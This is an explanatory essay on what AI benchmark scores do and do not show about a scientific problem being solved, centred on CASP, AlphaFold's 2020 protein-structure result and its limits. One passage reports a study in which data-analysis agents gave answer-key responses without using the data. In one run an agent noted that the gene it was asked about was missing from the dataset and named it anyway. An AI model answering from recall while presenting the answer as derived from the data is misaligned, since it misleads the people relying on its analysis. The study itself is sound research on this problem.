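# When an AI benchmark result shows that a scientific problem is solved

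## What "solved" can mean, and what a benchmark measures

On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a competition in predicting protein shapes, announced that the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), credited AlphaFold, a program from the London AI company DeepMind, with matching the accuracy of laboratory experiments on about two thirds of the test proteins.

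A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and what it does in a cell depends on that shape. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory takes expensive equipment and sometimes years, so biologists spent half a century trying to compute it from the order of the amino acids. CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested such attempts every two years since 1994.

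A scientific problem is a question or need that researchers in a field want resolved. A benchmark is a narrower, fixed task with a set of cases and a scoring rule, which lets people compare methods. Designing a benchmark for a problem involves a series of choices, and each of them can make it possible for a method to score well without resolving the problem.

### From a problem to a test

Someone has to choose a benchmark's cases. CASP uses proteins whose structures a laboratory is about to determine, or has determined but not yet released, so the sample depends on what laboratories could and wanted to measure that year. It is not a random sample of all proteins in nature. Selection is often looser in benchmarks for language models, the AI systems that generate text. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and found that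 more than a quarter used at least some cases because the data were readily available. One of the paper's examples is the reuse of questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

What a benchmark measures also depends on what participants may use. A CASP entrant may build on a template, the known structure of a related molecule. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit a prediction, and automatic servers have 72 hours. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024), a guide for people who organise such contests, quotes the machine-learning researcher Frank Hutter, who says that entrants are usually free to choose their approach, train beforehand on related data and combine several models. Under those rules, the ranking compares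 whole entries and does not show which part of the winning entry accounts for its success.

What a benchmark measures also depends on its scoring. CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the predicted backbone of a protein gets closer to the measured one. It tracks one carbon atom per amino acid and ignores the side groups. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs on which image-recognition programs competed in the 2010s. Each photograph had one official label, and a program could offer five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that a program answering "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a street scene labeled "miniature schnauzer" got full marks. A program with five sensible guesses about the same scene got nothing if none of them was the official label.

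The threshold is the lowest score that people count as good enough, and moving it can shift the date of a solution by years. A GDT_TS above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) says that, by that older standard, the best entries of 2018 had already solved the classical problem for most targets. The 2020 announcement used a threshold of 90.

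It used 90 because the reference answers themselves contain errors. Those errors set a ceiling on the score, which the CASP organisers put at roughly 90. Above that, the score alone can't show whether the prediction or the experiment is wrong. For one target in 2020, the best computed structures fitted the laboratory data better than the official structure did. ImageNet's reference answers have a different weakness. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of the photographs have more than one plausible label.

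### Blind tests, distribution shift and confidence

In a blind test, the participants do not know the answers when they submit, and ideally nobody does. Moult's slides for the 2020 CASP meeting, *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem* (2020), quote Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, as saying that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow", and a blind test is meant to rule out cheating.

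Such tests are hard to find. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) describes a dilemma in testing AI systems on research problems. If someone has already solved the problem, the system may look up the answer; if nobody has, there may be no reference answer to score against. CASP avoids this dilemma because laboratories keep producing answers that are not yet public, and weather forecasting avoids it because forecasts can be checked against the next day's weather, but many fields have no such supply of new answers.

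Answers also leak in ways that organisers don't foresee. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than a decade of contests hosted by the company Kaggle. In one, on spotting artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct class, so entrants could read the answers off the timestamps. Language models make leaks more likely because they train on so much of the internet. Every major model the Kaggle team had tried had learned the contents of the company's standard test datasets in detail. The team's rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model.

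Even a test without leaks measures performance only on the kind of case it contains. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a method and the cases it is later applied to. In 2019 a team rebuilt ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as it could, and established programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled.

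A confidence estimate is a method's prediction of how accurate its answer is, and calibration is how closely such predictions match actual accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. CASP requires an error estimate for every atom in every submitted structure. Someone who can rely on these estimates knows which answers to check in the laboratory.

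### Four claims in one word

A person who says that AI has solved a problem may be asserting any of four things:

1. A method reached a certain score on a benchmark.
2. The score holds for the whole class of cases that the problem covers, including those outside the test.
3. The method can replace the old one in use.
4. The field now has an answer to the question itself.

A problem can be solved in one of these senses and not in others. A method can be good enough for one laboratory's purpose while failing on much of the class, and it can replace an old technique without explaining anything. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that some critics of the 2020 announcement objected that AlphaFold gives a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds.

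A method can legitimately score well on a benchmark without replacing any existing work, as an invented example shows. Suppose an environmental agency grades rivers by the insect larvae that live in them. Technicians sort about 200 larvae per sample under a microscope, and the grade depends heavily on a few stoneflies, which disappear first as water quality declines. A university team builds a benchmark of 5,000 photographs, each showing one clean larva with a label that two experts agreed on. The team sets the threshold at 95%, the rate at which a third expert matches the labels. A program then scores 97% on photographs that nobody outside the team has seen.

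The score is accurate and may well hold for any photograph of that kind. But a 3% error rate means six mistakes in a sample of 200 larvae, and if two or three of them fall among the four or five stoneflies, the river can get the wrong grade. Real samples also contain mud, broken specimens and species missing from the photographs. Because the program gives no usable confidence estimates, a technician still has to check all 200 larvae under a microscope, so the agency saves no time.

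### What a score supports

Psychologists and designers of school examinations ran into this difficulty long before machine learning did, and developed validity theory to deal with it. In the argument-based version, which Freiesleben and Zezulka take from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, a test is not valid or invalid in itself. Validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of its scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to benchmarks in science, with CASP as their example of how far these have come: the work behind AlphaFold won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. They write the idea as

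M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, A for additional assumptions and I for the inference someone wants to draw. The procedure has four steps. State the inference; list the conditions under which it would hold; collect evidence for and against each condition; then cut the inference back to what the evidence supports, and if necessary begin again. Freiesleben and Zezulka work through five kinds of inference.

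| Inference | What it asserts | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | New cases of the same kind will give the same score | The test cases are independent of the model, come independently from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The score carries over to other benchmarks for the task | Results are similar on related tasks and data, and one scoring rule is informative about others |
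| Conceptualization | The score reflects the task itself, such as recognising images | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, its data represent the classes, and its scoring rule reflects success |
| Predictability | The best score marks the limit of what any method could reach | The models are diverse, the data plentiful, and the relevant features are among them |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a stated way | The rule for acting serves its purpose, is fair across groups and does no wider harm |

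Only generalization is mainly a matter of statistics. A test with n cases yields an average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to case i, yᵢ is the reference answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. If the three conditions in the first row hold, the law of large numbers brings this average close to the expected error over the whole population of such cases. The other inferences need evidence from outside the test. The claim that a method can replace the old one depends on the decision row as well as the rows about performance. No row covers questions such as why a protein chain folds as it does, because every row concerns how well a method performs or what to do about it.

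The reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that these percentages do not carry over to other photographs, since small changes in the data cause large drops in accuracy. The programs' ranking mostly does carry over. So an ImageNet result is evidence that one program is better than another, but not that a program misreads 3.57% of photographs in general.

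Low scores can also mislead, because they may reflect gaps in the data rather than a limit on what can be predicted. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submitted models predicted how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, for example their school grades. The best score for material hardship was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. But the data covered only 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 recorded features, and later interviews revealed influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's support from people outside her immediate family.

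An argument can also fail when each step is sound but the steps don't connect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines one study that measures a model's average score on legal questions and another that measures how often a defect survives a lawyer's review. Each may be correct, but together they don't support using the product until someone shows that the first quantity predicts the second. The real case Reynolds cites involved no benchmark score. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented answers) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

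The conceptualization row overlaps with an older term, construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are somewhat rough because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks directly. In some cases, scores on tests with the same format correlated more strongly than scores on tests of the same supposed ability.

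### Correct answers without the data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) checked construct validity answer by answer in an experiment on AI agents that work as data analysts. Each agent receives a question and a dataset, writes and runs its own code, and returns an answer, which the benchmark compares with an answer key. People usually assume that a match shows the agent derived its answer from the data.

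Zhang and Li took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells from the benchmark BAISBench and prepared several versions of the data for each. One version shuffled and renamed entries but left the evidence intact. Another removed the evidence for the official answer, for instance by deleting the gene in question. A third reversed the evidence, so that the data pointed to a different option. They confirmed with a statistic fixed in advance that every edit had worked. They then ran the same agents on every version, and also ran most of the agents on the questions without any data.

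The agents running Anthropic's Claude models were 95% correct with the original data and 83% correct with no data. After the withdrawal they still received 77% of the credit, and when the evidence was reversed they followed it in only 61% of runs. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the withdrawal and followed the reversal, the figure fell to 41%. In one run the agent had to name the gene that marks a certain cell type in tendon tissue. It noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset, answered PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks.

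The agents could do the analysis. On the ten questions about particular genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Their prior knowledge had apparently been interfering with their use of the data.

This is a small study, and the 41% needs careful reading. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions suited the method, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the data did not support the official answer. The questions had no "insufficient data" option, which pushes an agent towards guessing. A human scientist might also distrust data that contradict textbook biology, although in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. An agent can both remember an answer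 and compute it, so the remaining correct answers were not necessarily recalled. The benchmark does not separate recall from computation, so its 95% is weak evidence about how the agents would handle a finding that is in no textbook. On four synthetic genetics problems, where memory offers little help, the three Claude models scored 42%, 17% and 0%, though those problems were probably harder in other ways.

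### Why competitions spread, and what they reward

Despite these gaps, a benchmark with a referee improved on what came before. Early AI researchers promised machine translation or computer vision within a few years and did not deliver, and their main American funder, the defence research agency DARPA, had no good way to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted what became known as the common task framework. All entrants get the same training data and agree to the same scoring method, and an independent referee runs their entries on test data that none of them has seen.

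The referee matters because self-reported scores mislead even when nobody cheats. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network 1,000 times to fit a simple wavy curve, changing only the random starting values. The runs fitted the training stretch almost equally well. On a wider stretch of the curve, their typical error averaged 67 but ranged from about 29 to 185, so a researcher who reported only the best run would be reporting the result of lucky starting values.

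Competitions reward the score. Kutz and colleagues, who want many more competitions in science, complain that machine-learning researchers have dismissed new algorithms over fractions of a percentage point. They add that such contests cannot judge mathematical rigour. Fields may also drift towards questions that are easy to score. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that this is happening, and cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrowing of the topics that scientists studied. That analysis covers AI in general, so it is only weak evidence about contests.

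A good competition also takes a long time to build. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) argues that CASP's organisers spent two decades defining their problem and maintaining a community around it, and that without this work it would have been hard to show progress on protein structure, even with sophisticated neural networks.

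## Predicting the shape of a single protein chain

Biologists can read the amino acid sequences of proteins from their genes cheaply and in bulk, but measuring a protein's shape is much slower. According to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement on the day of the CASP results, the main public database then held about 180 million protein sequences, while the archive of measured structures held about 170,000.

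The hope of computing the missing shapes rests on a proposal the chemist Christian Anfinsen made when he accepted a Nobel Prize in 1972, that a protein's sequence alone should determine its structure. A program cannot try every shape, because a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible arrangements by Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 estimate. Yet real proteins fold into one spontaneously, some within milliseconds.

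The reference answers come from three laboratory techniques with different weaknesses. In X-ray crystallography, researchers work out the shape from how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) combines images of frozen molecules and works better for large assemblies. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) provides distances between atoms, which researchers use to construct a structure.

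### How a CASP round works

The biologist John Moult and others set up CASP because published successes in structure prediction were no longer believable, and they wanted a way to settle which were real. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that methods which looked decisive in the early 1990s did poorly in practical use. Some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure.

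Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not released, and entrants return up to five predictions for each. Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare the predictions with the measured structures. In 2020, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions across all categories. Laboratories supplied 52 structures in time, 42 of them from X-ray crystallography, seven from cryo-EM and three from NMR.

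Many large proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that may be joined by a flexible link. If a program gets two domains right but the angle between them wrong, only one domain at a time will line up with the measured structure, and the score for the whole protein falls sharply. CASP therefore scores proteins in evaluation units, which may be smaller than a whole protein. There were 96 units in 2020. The organisers set the boundaries partly by comparing how well entrants predicted the domains separately and together. In 2024 the assessors kept domains together only if most groups had predicted their relative position correctly. Splitting a protein gives programs credit for correct domains even when the angle between them is wrong, but it also leaves some real errors out of the headline figures. A separate assessment in 2020 examined how domains fit together in ten proteins.

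### RMSD and GDT_TS

Both of CASP's common measures start by laying the predicted structure over the measured one. For each amino acid in the chain (a residue), the assessors take the distance dᵢ between the predicted and measured positions of its central carbon atom. The distances are in ångströms (Å), and one ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. The root mean square deviation over N residues is

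RMSD = √( (1/N) Σ dᵢ² )

Squaring gives large errors a great deal of weight, so one misplaced stretch can dominate the result. GDT_TS avoids this by counting residues instead:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of the correct position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on.

Suppose a protein has 100 residues. A prediction places 92 of them within 1 Å, but the other eight, which form a loop that binds another molecule, are all more than 8 Å off. Each of the four percentages is 92, so the GDT_TS is 92, above the threshold of 90, but a chemist who needs the shape of the loop can't use the prediction. If the 92 good residues are each off by 0.5 Å and the loop residues by 10 Å, the RMSD is about 2.9 Å. A second prediction in which every residue is off by 1.5 Å has an RMSD of 1.5 Å, but its GDT_TS is 75 because no residue is within 1 Å. The first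 prediction has the better GDT_TS but the worse RMSD, and the second is probably more useful to the chemist.

CASP preferred GDT_TS because it gives credit for the correct parts of a poor prediction, and for most of CASP's history the predictions were poor. Lupas and colleagues offer a rough guide to the scale:

| GDT_TS | What it roughly means |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Largely random |
| About 50 | The overall fold is right |
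| About 70 | The fold is accurate both overall and locally |
| Above 80 | Details are increasingly right |
| Above 95 | As accurate as a structure built from experimental data |

By 2020 the best predictions were accurate enough for RMSD to be informative too. In that year's round, a GDT_TS of 90 corresponded to an RMSD of about 1.5 Å, and 80 to about 2.5 Å.

### The 2020 result

In the first CASP, predictions for proteins without a template were essentially random. After the second, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Progress largely stalled between 2002 and 2016.

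The stall ended when an old idea finally worked. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other. By comparing the sequences of many related proteins, a program can guess which residues touch, and enough correct guesses determine the fold. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20% of the most confident guesses about contacts between distant parts of the chain were right. Better statistics raised this to nearly 50% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to around 70% in 2018. DeepMind won that year with the first AlphaFold, although it had the best prediction in only about a third of cases.

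The 2020 version, AlphaFold2, also starts from a set of related sequences. It refines this information together with a table of residue pairs, and in each pass it can give more weight to the sequences that seem most informative. The first AlphaFold predicted distances, which a separate step turned into a structure. AlphaFold2 outputs the atoms' coordinates directly, so DeepMind could train the whole system to get the final structure right. DeepMind trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured.

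AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest class of proteins, those with no detectable relative of known structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues plotted the best prediction for each of the 96 units against the unit's difficulty. The trend line fell from about 95 for the easiest units to about 85 for the hardest, where it had been a little above 60 two years earlier. About two thirds of the units scored above 90. In the hardest class, about 30% scored above 90 and 75% scored at least 80. Another group beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets.

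For almost a decade, Lupas's team had X-ray data from a receptor in a microbe's membrane but could not work out the structure from them. The receptor served as a check against cheating because there was no solved structure to leak. The team solved it readily using AlphaFold2's prediction as a starting point. That prediction scored around 80, well below the threshold of 90. The next best groups scored about 55, and their predictions were poor starting points.

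AlphaFold2 also estimates the error in each residue's position. It averaged 0.91 on CASP's measure of how well such estimates match the actual errors, where 1 is perfect. Some of its worse results were on proteins whose measured structures were doubtful.

Programs that assess other programs' predictions had seemed usefully accurate in CASP's regular contest, but they did much worse when researchers needed them early in the Covid-19 pandemic. CASP participants predicted ten coronavirus proteins of unknown structure and used many such programs to choose among the results. The programs' assessments differed widely. Laboratories later solved two of the structures, and AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one assessment program had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that CASP's way of testing these programs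 was misleading. AlphaFold2's own error estimates were therefore a large part of why people could use its structures without a measured structure for comparison.

### Where the threshold of 90 came from

The organisers based their ceiling of about 90 on the trend lines of earlier rounds, which reached roughly that score for the easiest proteins. According to DeepMind's announcement, Moult said that scientists "informally" regard 90 as competitive with experiment.

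A plateau in scores is weak evidence of a ceiling. Earlier scores could have levelled off at 90 because of experimental error or because the old template-based methods could do no better. The 2020 results suggest that the methods were at least part of the reason. The new trend line started at 95, and every unit in the easiest class scored 90 or more. Many scored above 95, which could not happen if experimental error capped the score at 90. A direct estimate of the ceiling would compare independent measurements of the same protein.

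Lupas and colleagues put experimental accuracy at 95 instead. AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4, so at least half of its predictions fell short of that standard, although the same paper describes 92.4 as within the range of experimental structures. A single figure probably doesn't suit every protein. Predictions agreed less closely with lower-resolution X-ray structures and with cryo-EM structures, so the highest achievable score seems to vary.

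The choice between a threshold of 90 and one of 95 changes the share of proteins that count as solved, but it matters less to whether the predictions were useful. A score of 80 can be enough for one purpose, as the receptor structure shows, but the binding loop in the example above shows that 92 can be too low for another.

### The lowest scores

Before 2020, when a prediction and a measurement disagreed, the prediction was almost always wrong. The organisers could no longer safely assume this, so they re-examined the disagreements.

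Two of the three lowest scores were for NMR structures. For one of these, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's data better than the reference structure did, so the reference was wrong. The other protein moves between several shapes, and the best predictions may match one of them. A single reference structure is a poor standard for such a protein, so the low score is weak evidence about whether the predictions were accurate.

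The third was a building block of a bacterial flagellum, the tail that a bacterium swims with. The laboratory's structure contains 52 protein molecules, and part of each block's fold occupies the matching position in its neighbour. Entrants did not know how the blocks fitted together and predicted one block on its own. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the wrong prediction was not a computational failure, but concede that it describes the protein in the living cell less well. That is fair to the entrants, but a biologist who ran the program on this sequence would have got the wrong shape, so the case counts against the claim that the method works for the whole class of proteins.

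Smaller disagreements often came from the crystals used in X-ray work. Molecules in a crystal press against each other, which can bend a loop. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, studied seven proteins in which small regions differed from the measured structure. Of the 105 residues involved, 64 lay close to a contact with a neighbouring molecule, while crystal contacts don't explain the differences in the other 41. For the 64, the prediction is probably closer than the measurement to the shape in the cell.

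These cases cover at most ten of the roughly 32 units that scored below 90. For the rest, the evidence is only statistical. Well-studied protein families tend to have many known relatives and also to give sharp X-ray data. In the easiest class, 90% of the measured structures came from higher-resolution X-ray work, while most in the hardest class came from lower-resolution X-ray data, cryo-EM or NMR. The ten-point drop between easy and hard proteins could therefore reflect worse predictions, worse measurements or both, and the organisers say they cannot separate the two.

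### What the organisers declared, and what others made of it

In their published overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the results "a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins", in the sense that their accuracy rivals that of experiment. They later narrow the claim to "single, ordered, proteins", which excludes proteins without a fixed shape, and also use the phrase "almost complete solution". They add that this was probably the first time artificial intelligence had solved a serious scientific problem.

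The opening of DeepMind's announcement is less careful. Its title calls AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", and its first paragraph attributes that judgement to CASP's organisers but leaves out their limit to single proteins. Much later, DeepMind acknowledges that some predictions will be imperfect and that there is still much to learn about how proteins form complexes and interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules. The announcement also quotes Moult describing the problem as "how do proteins fold up", which could mean either the final shape or the process of getting there.

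Lupas and colleagues answered yes for most proteins, provided that the program has access to the sequence and structure databases and that the protein folds. But they called the result a first step, because a protein's sequence also determines how it moves, what it binds to and where in the cell it ends up. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) took a similar position, calling AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science so far.

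### The process of folding

Some scientists objected that "the protein folding problem" had always meant more than predicting a final shape. Folding@home, a project that simulates protein motion on computers around the world, made this case in *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance*. The article separates the structure prediction problem, on which AlphaFold had made a large advance, from the folding mechanism problem, which is how the loose chain reaches its final shape. It includes an anecdote about a scientist who congratulated a speaker on solving protein folding, then pointed to a colleague who had "solved it at least three times". Folding@home and DeepMind both had a stake in the matter, Folding@home because the mechanism was its original subject.

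Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply to two versions of the objection. One is that a true solution should work from the protein's own sequence, because a chain folds in the cell without information about related proteins. In 2016 and 2018, accuracy on the hardest proteins dropped when few related sequences were available, but in 2020 it did not. In a much larger sample, AlphaFold2's developers found a drop for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, although some predictions were highly accurate with only one. So accuracy still depended on related sequences, but much less than before.

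The other version is that a solution must include the folding process. The organisers trace this to a 1968 paper's argument that a protein has too many possible shapes to find the right one without a specific route. They call the argument fallacious. The chain's free energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards the final shape, and researchers have designed many proteins that fold properly without designing a route.

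This is a good reason to think that a program can predict a protein's final shape without modelling the path the protein takes to reach it. It doesn't show what that path is, which is the question Folding@home studies. In CASP, both the reference answers and the entries were finished structures, so no score could be evidence about the folding process. The fourth claim that "solved" can express, that the field has an answer to its question, holds here only if the question was about the final shape. Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics the complaints that a solution implies understanding and should work from a single sequence. But they treat the folding path as a real part of the folding problem that lies outside AlphaFold2's scope.

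The organisers infer that AlphaFold2 has generalised from known structures in some serious sense, but that it has not learned the physical forces as physicists understand them. Two of the hardest proteins in 2020 had sites that hold a zinc atom, and another protein held two haems, the iron-containing groups that carry oxygen in blood. AlphaFold2 placed the surrounding residues accurately although its calculation included no zinc or haem. A simulation of the physical forces would normally need the zinc to hold the residues around it in place.

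### Scores since 2020

AlphaFold2's lead did not last, because DeepMind published the method and nearly everyone adopted it. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found a small improvement on single proteins between 2020 and 2022 and almost none between 2022 and 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 in the meantime. (Predictions of protein complexes improved enormously in 2022 but still fell short of experiment in 2024, and those of RNA without a template remained poor.)

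The organisers read the plateau as a sign that predictions of most single proteins agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. Two observations support this interpretation. Groups kept eliminating bad predictions without raising their best scores, as one would expect near a ceiling. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, also found that predictions agreed less well with measured structures that broke more of the known rules of protein chemistry. However, the plateau could also have arisen because most entrants relied on versions of the same program and shared its weaknesses.

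Yuan and colleagues report that in 2024 the best prediction from any group had the right fold for every unit. For one fragment of a bird virus protein, though, very few entries were correct. The laboratory had used a shortened version of the natural chain, and one end appears to have folded back on itself as a result. Most entrants predicted the long helix that the full-length protein would probably have. Each group came close to the best available prediction on only about 20% of units, and most groups were poor at picking the best of their own attempts. A biologist who runs one program once will probably get somewhat worse results than the field's best.

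Low scores were concentrated in large proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted 54 units in 2024, and for 21 of them even the best prediction scored below 90. Only three of the 21 came from proteins shorter than 500 residues, and one of those three was an NMR structure. Yuan and colleagues, who divided the same round into 74 units, attribute the size effect mainly to the scoring. GDT_TS applies the same distance limits to proteins of every length, but small errors add up along a chain. If a bend near the middle is wrong by 5 degrees, a residue 50 Å away moves by about 4 Å and one 100 Å away by almost 9 Å, which is outside even the loosest limit. This can happen even when the local structure is perfect throughout. The overall shape is still somewhat wrong, but the same low score is a less serious failing for a large protein than for a small one.

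Other errors do look like failures of prediction. In a bacterial defence protein, most groups got the orientation of a loop wrong, because the loop's shape depends on a binding partner. In an enzyme with slightly bent helices, most groups predicted longer, straight ones, possibly because most helices in the training data are regular. The public servers for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 also tended to predict a bend in a long tail fibre from a virus that infects bacteria. One team knew that such fibres are normally straight, so it predicted the fibre in three overlapping segments and joined them, which improved its result considerably.

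CASP (2026) closed submissions for the next round on 11 September 2026, and the results came out at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first on single proteins, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by Mao and Yang (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel, then selects among their structures. The report gives rankings but no scores, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

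### Coding agents without AlphaFold

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI can predict protein structures, the one task AlphaFold was built for. Twelve coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had to predict the structures of proteins from the 2024 CASP round within a fixed time. They could write and run their own programs but could not use other neural networks, which ruled out AlphaFold. They had access to databases of sequences and structures in one setting but not in the other.

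The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. On the rough scale above, that is a drop from a broadly correct fold to a nearly random one. Even with the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold3 only where a close template existed. On proteins where a template search found nothing, they averaged less than half of AlphaFold3's score. They were also barely better than chance at using standard energy calculations to choose the better of two attempts.

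Zheng concludes that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents at this task. This is partly fair, because a score of 56.9 would have been impressive for hard proteins before 2018, and nobody built these agents to fold proteins. But the test was not blind. The targets date from 2024, so the score with databases is informative only if the agents could not look up the measured structures, or those of close relatives, published since then.

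Removing the databases doesn't remove what a model learned in training, either. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave language models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could predict it, but not when Tu shuffled the sequence, and none of the other companies' models he tested could predict it. The latest Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins first made public in August 2026 that had no close earlier relative, so they had learned patterns that carry over to new sequences, not just memorised old ones. Predicting a sequence is a different task from predicting a shape, though. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, tested an earlier Claude model on structures, checked its written reasoning for signs of memorisation, and argues that recall accounts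 for what such models can do. Zheng's result fits that view in one respect, because what Fable 5.2 had learned about sequences was not enough to produce a correct fold for the typical protein without a database.

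## Protein complexes, RNA and molecules with several shapes

In 2020 the CASP organisers limited their claim to single, ordered proteins. Many proteins work attached to other proteins, cells also rely on folded RNA molecules, and some molecules switch between shapes. CASP had tested predictions of protein complexes since 2014, and in 2022 it added pilot tests for RNA and for molecules with several shapes. The new methods did well on most complexes, poorly on molecules with several shapes, and worst on RNA.

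### Complexes

A complex consists of two or more chains, or subunits, packed against each other. To score the interface between them, assessors list the pairs of residues from different chains that touch in the measured structure, and make the same list for the prediction. If the measured list has M contacts, the predicted list has P, and C contacts appear in both, then

interface score = 2C / (M + P)

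Suppose the measured interface has 50 contacts and a program predicts 60, of which 44 are correct. The score is 88/110, or 0.8. The prediction misses six real contacts and includes 16 false ones.

Interface scores rose greatly between 2020 and 2022, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the rise directly to AlphaFold's methods. In 2024 entrants predicted 40 complexes, and the average and median scores were both around 0.8. That was slightly higher than in 2022, but the targets may have been slightly easier. Nobody has measured the ceiling for this score. The organisers think it is probably above 0.8, and conclude that predictions of complexes have not yet reached experimental accuracy.

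The average doesn't show how widely results varied between targets. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right.

Most groups used AlphaFold3 or a version of AlphaFold2 adapted to complexes. The best groups improved on the standard programs partly by making far more attempts. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that AlphaFold3 was slightly better than AlphaFold2 on complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold2 made very many attempts.

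Extra predictions are useful only to someone who can pick out the good ones. In 2024 the MassiveFold team gave all entrants about 8,000 predictions for each of many targets. This helped some weaker groups but did not generally improve the best results. When programs tried to choose the most accurate interface from such a collection, even the best programs' choices typically scored about 0.1 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best structure available.

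AlphaFold also gives each interface its own score, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the interface is right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts these scores into probabilities that an interface exceeds a chosen quality threshold. It uses isotonic calibration, which fits a curve to cases with known answers and requires that the probability never fall as the score rises. The resulting probabilities are well calibrated, which helps a biologist decide whether to trust a structure. But a curve that never falls cannot reverse the order of two predictions, so calibration won't correct the choice when AlphaFold scores the wrong prediction highest.

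### Why antibodies are hard

An antibody is an immune system protein that binds to a particular target molecule, called its antigen. Many modern drugs are antibodies, so companies want to know exactly where and how they bind.

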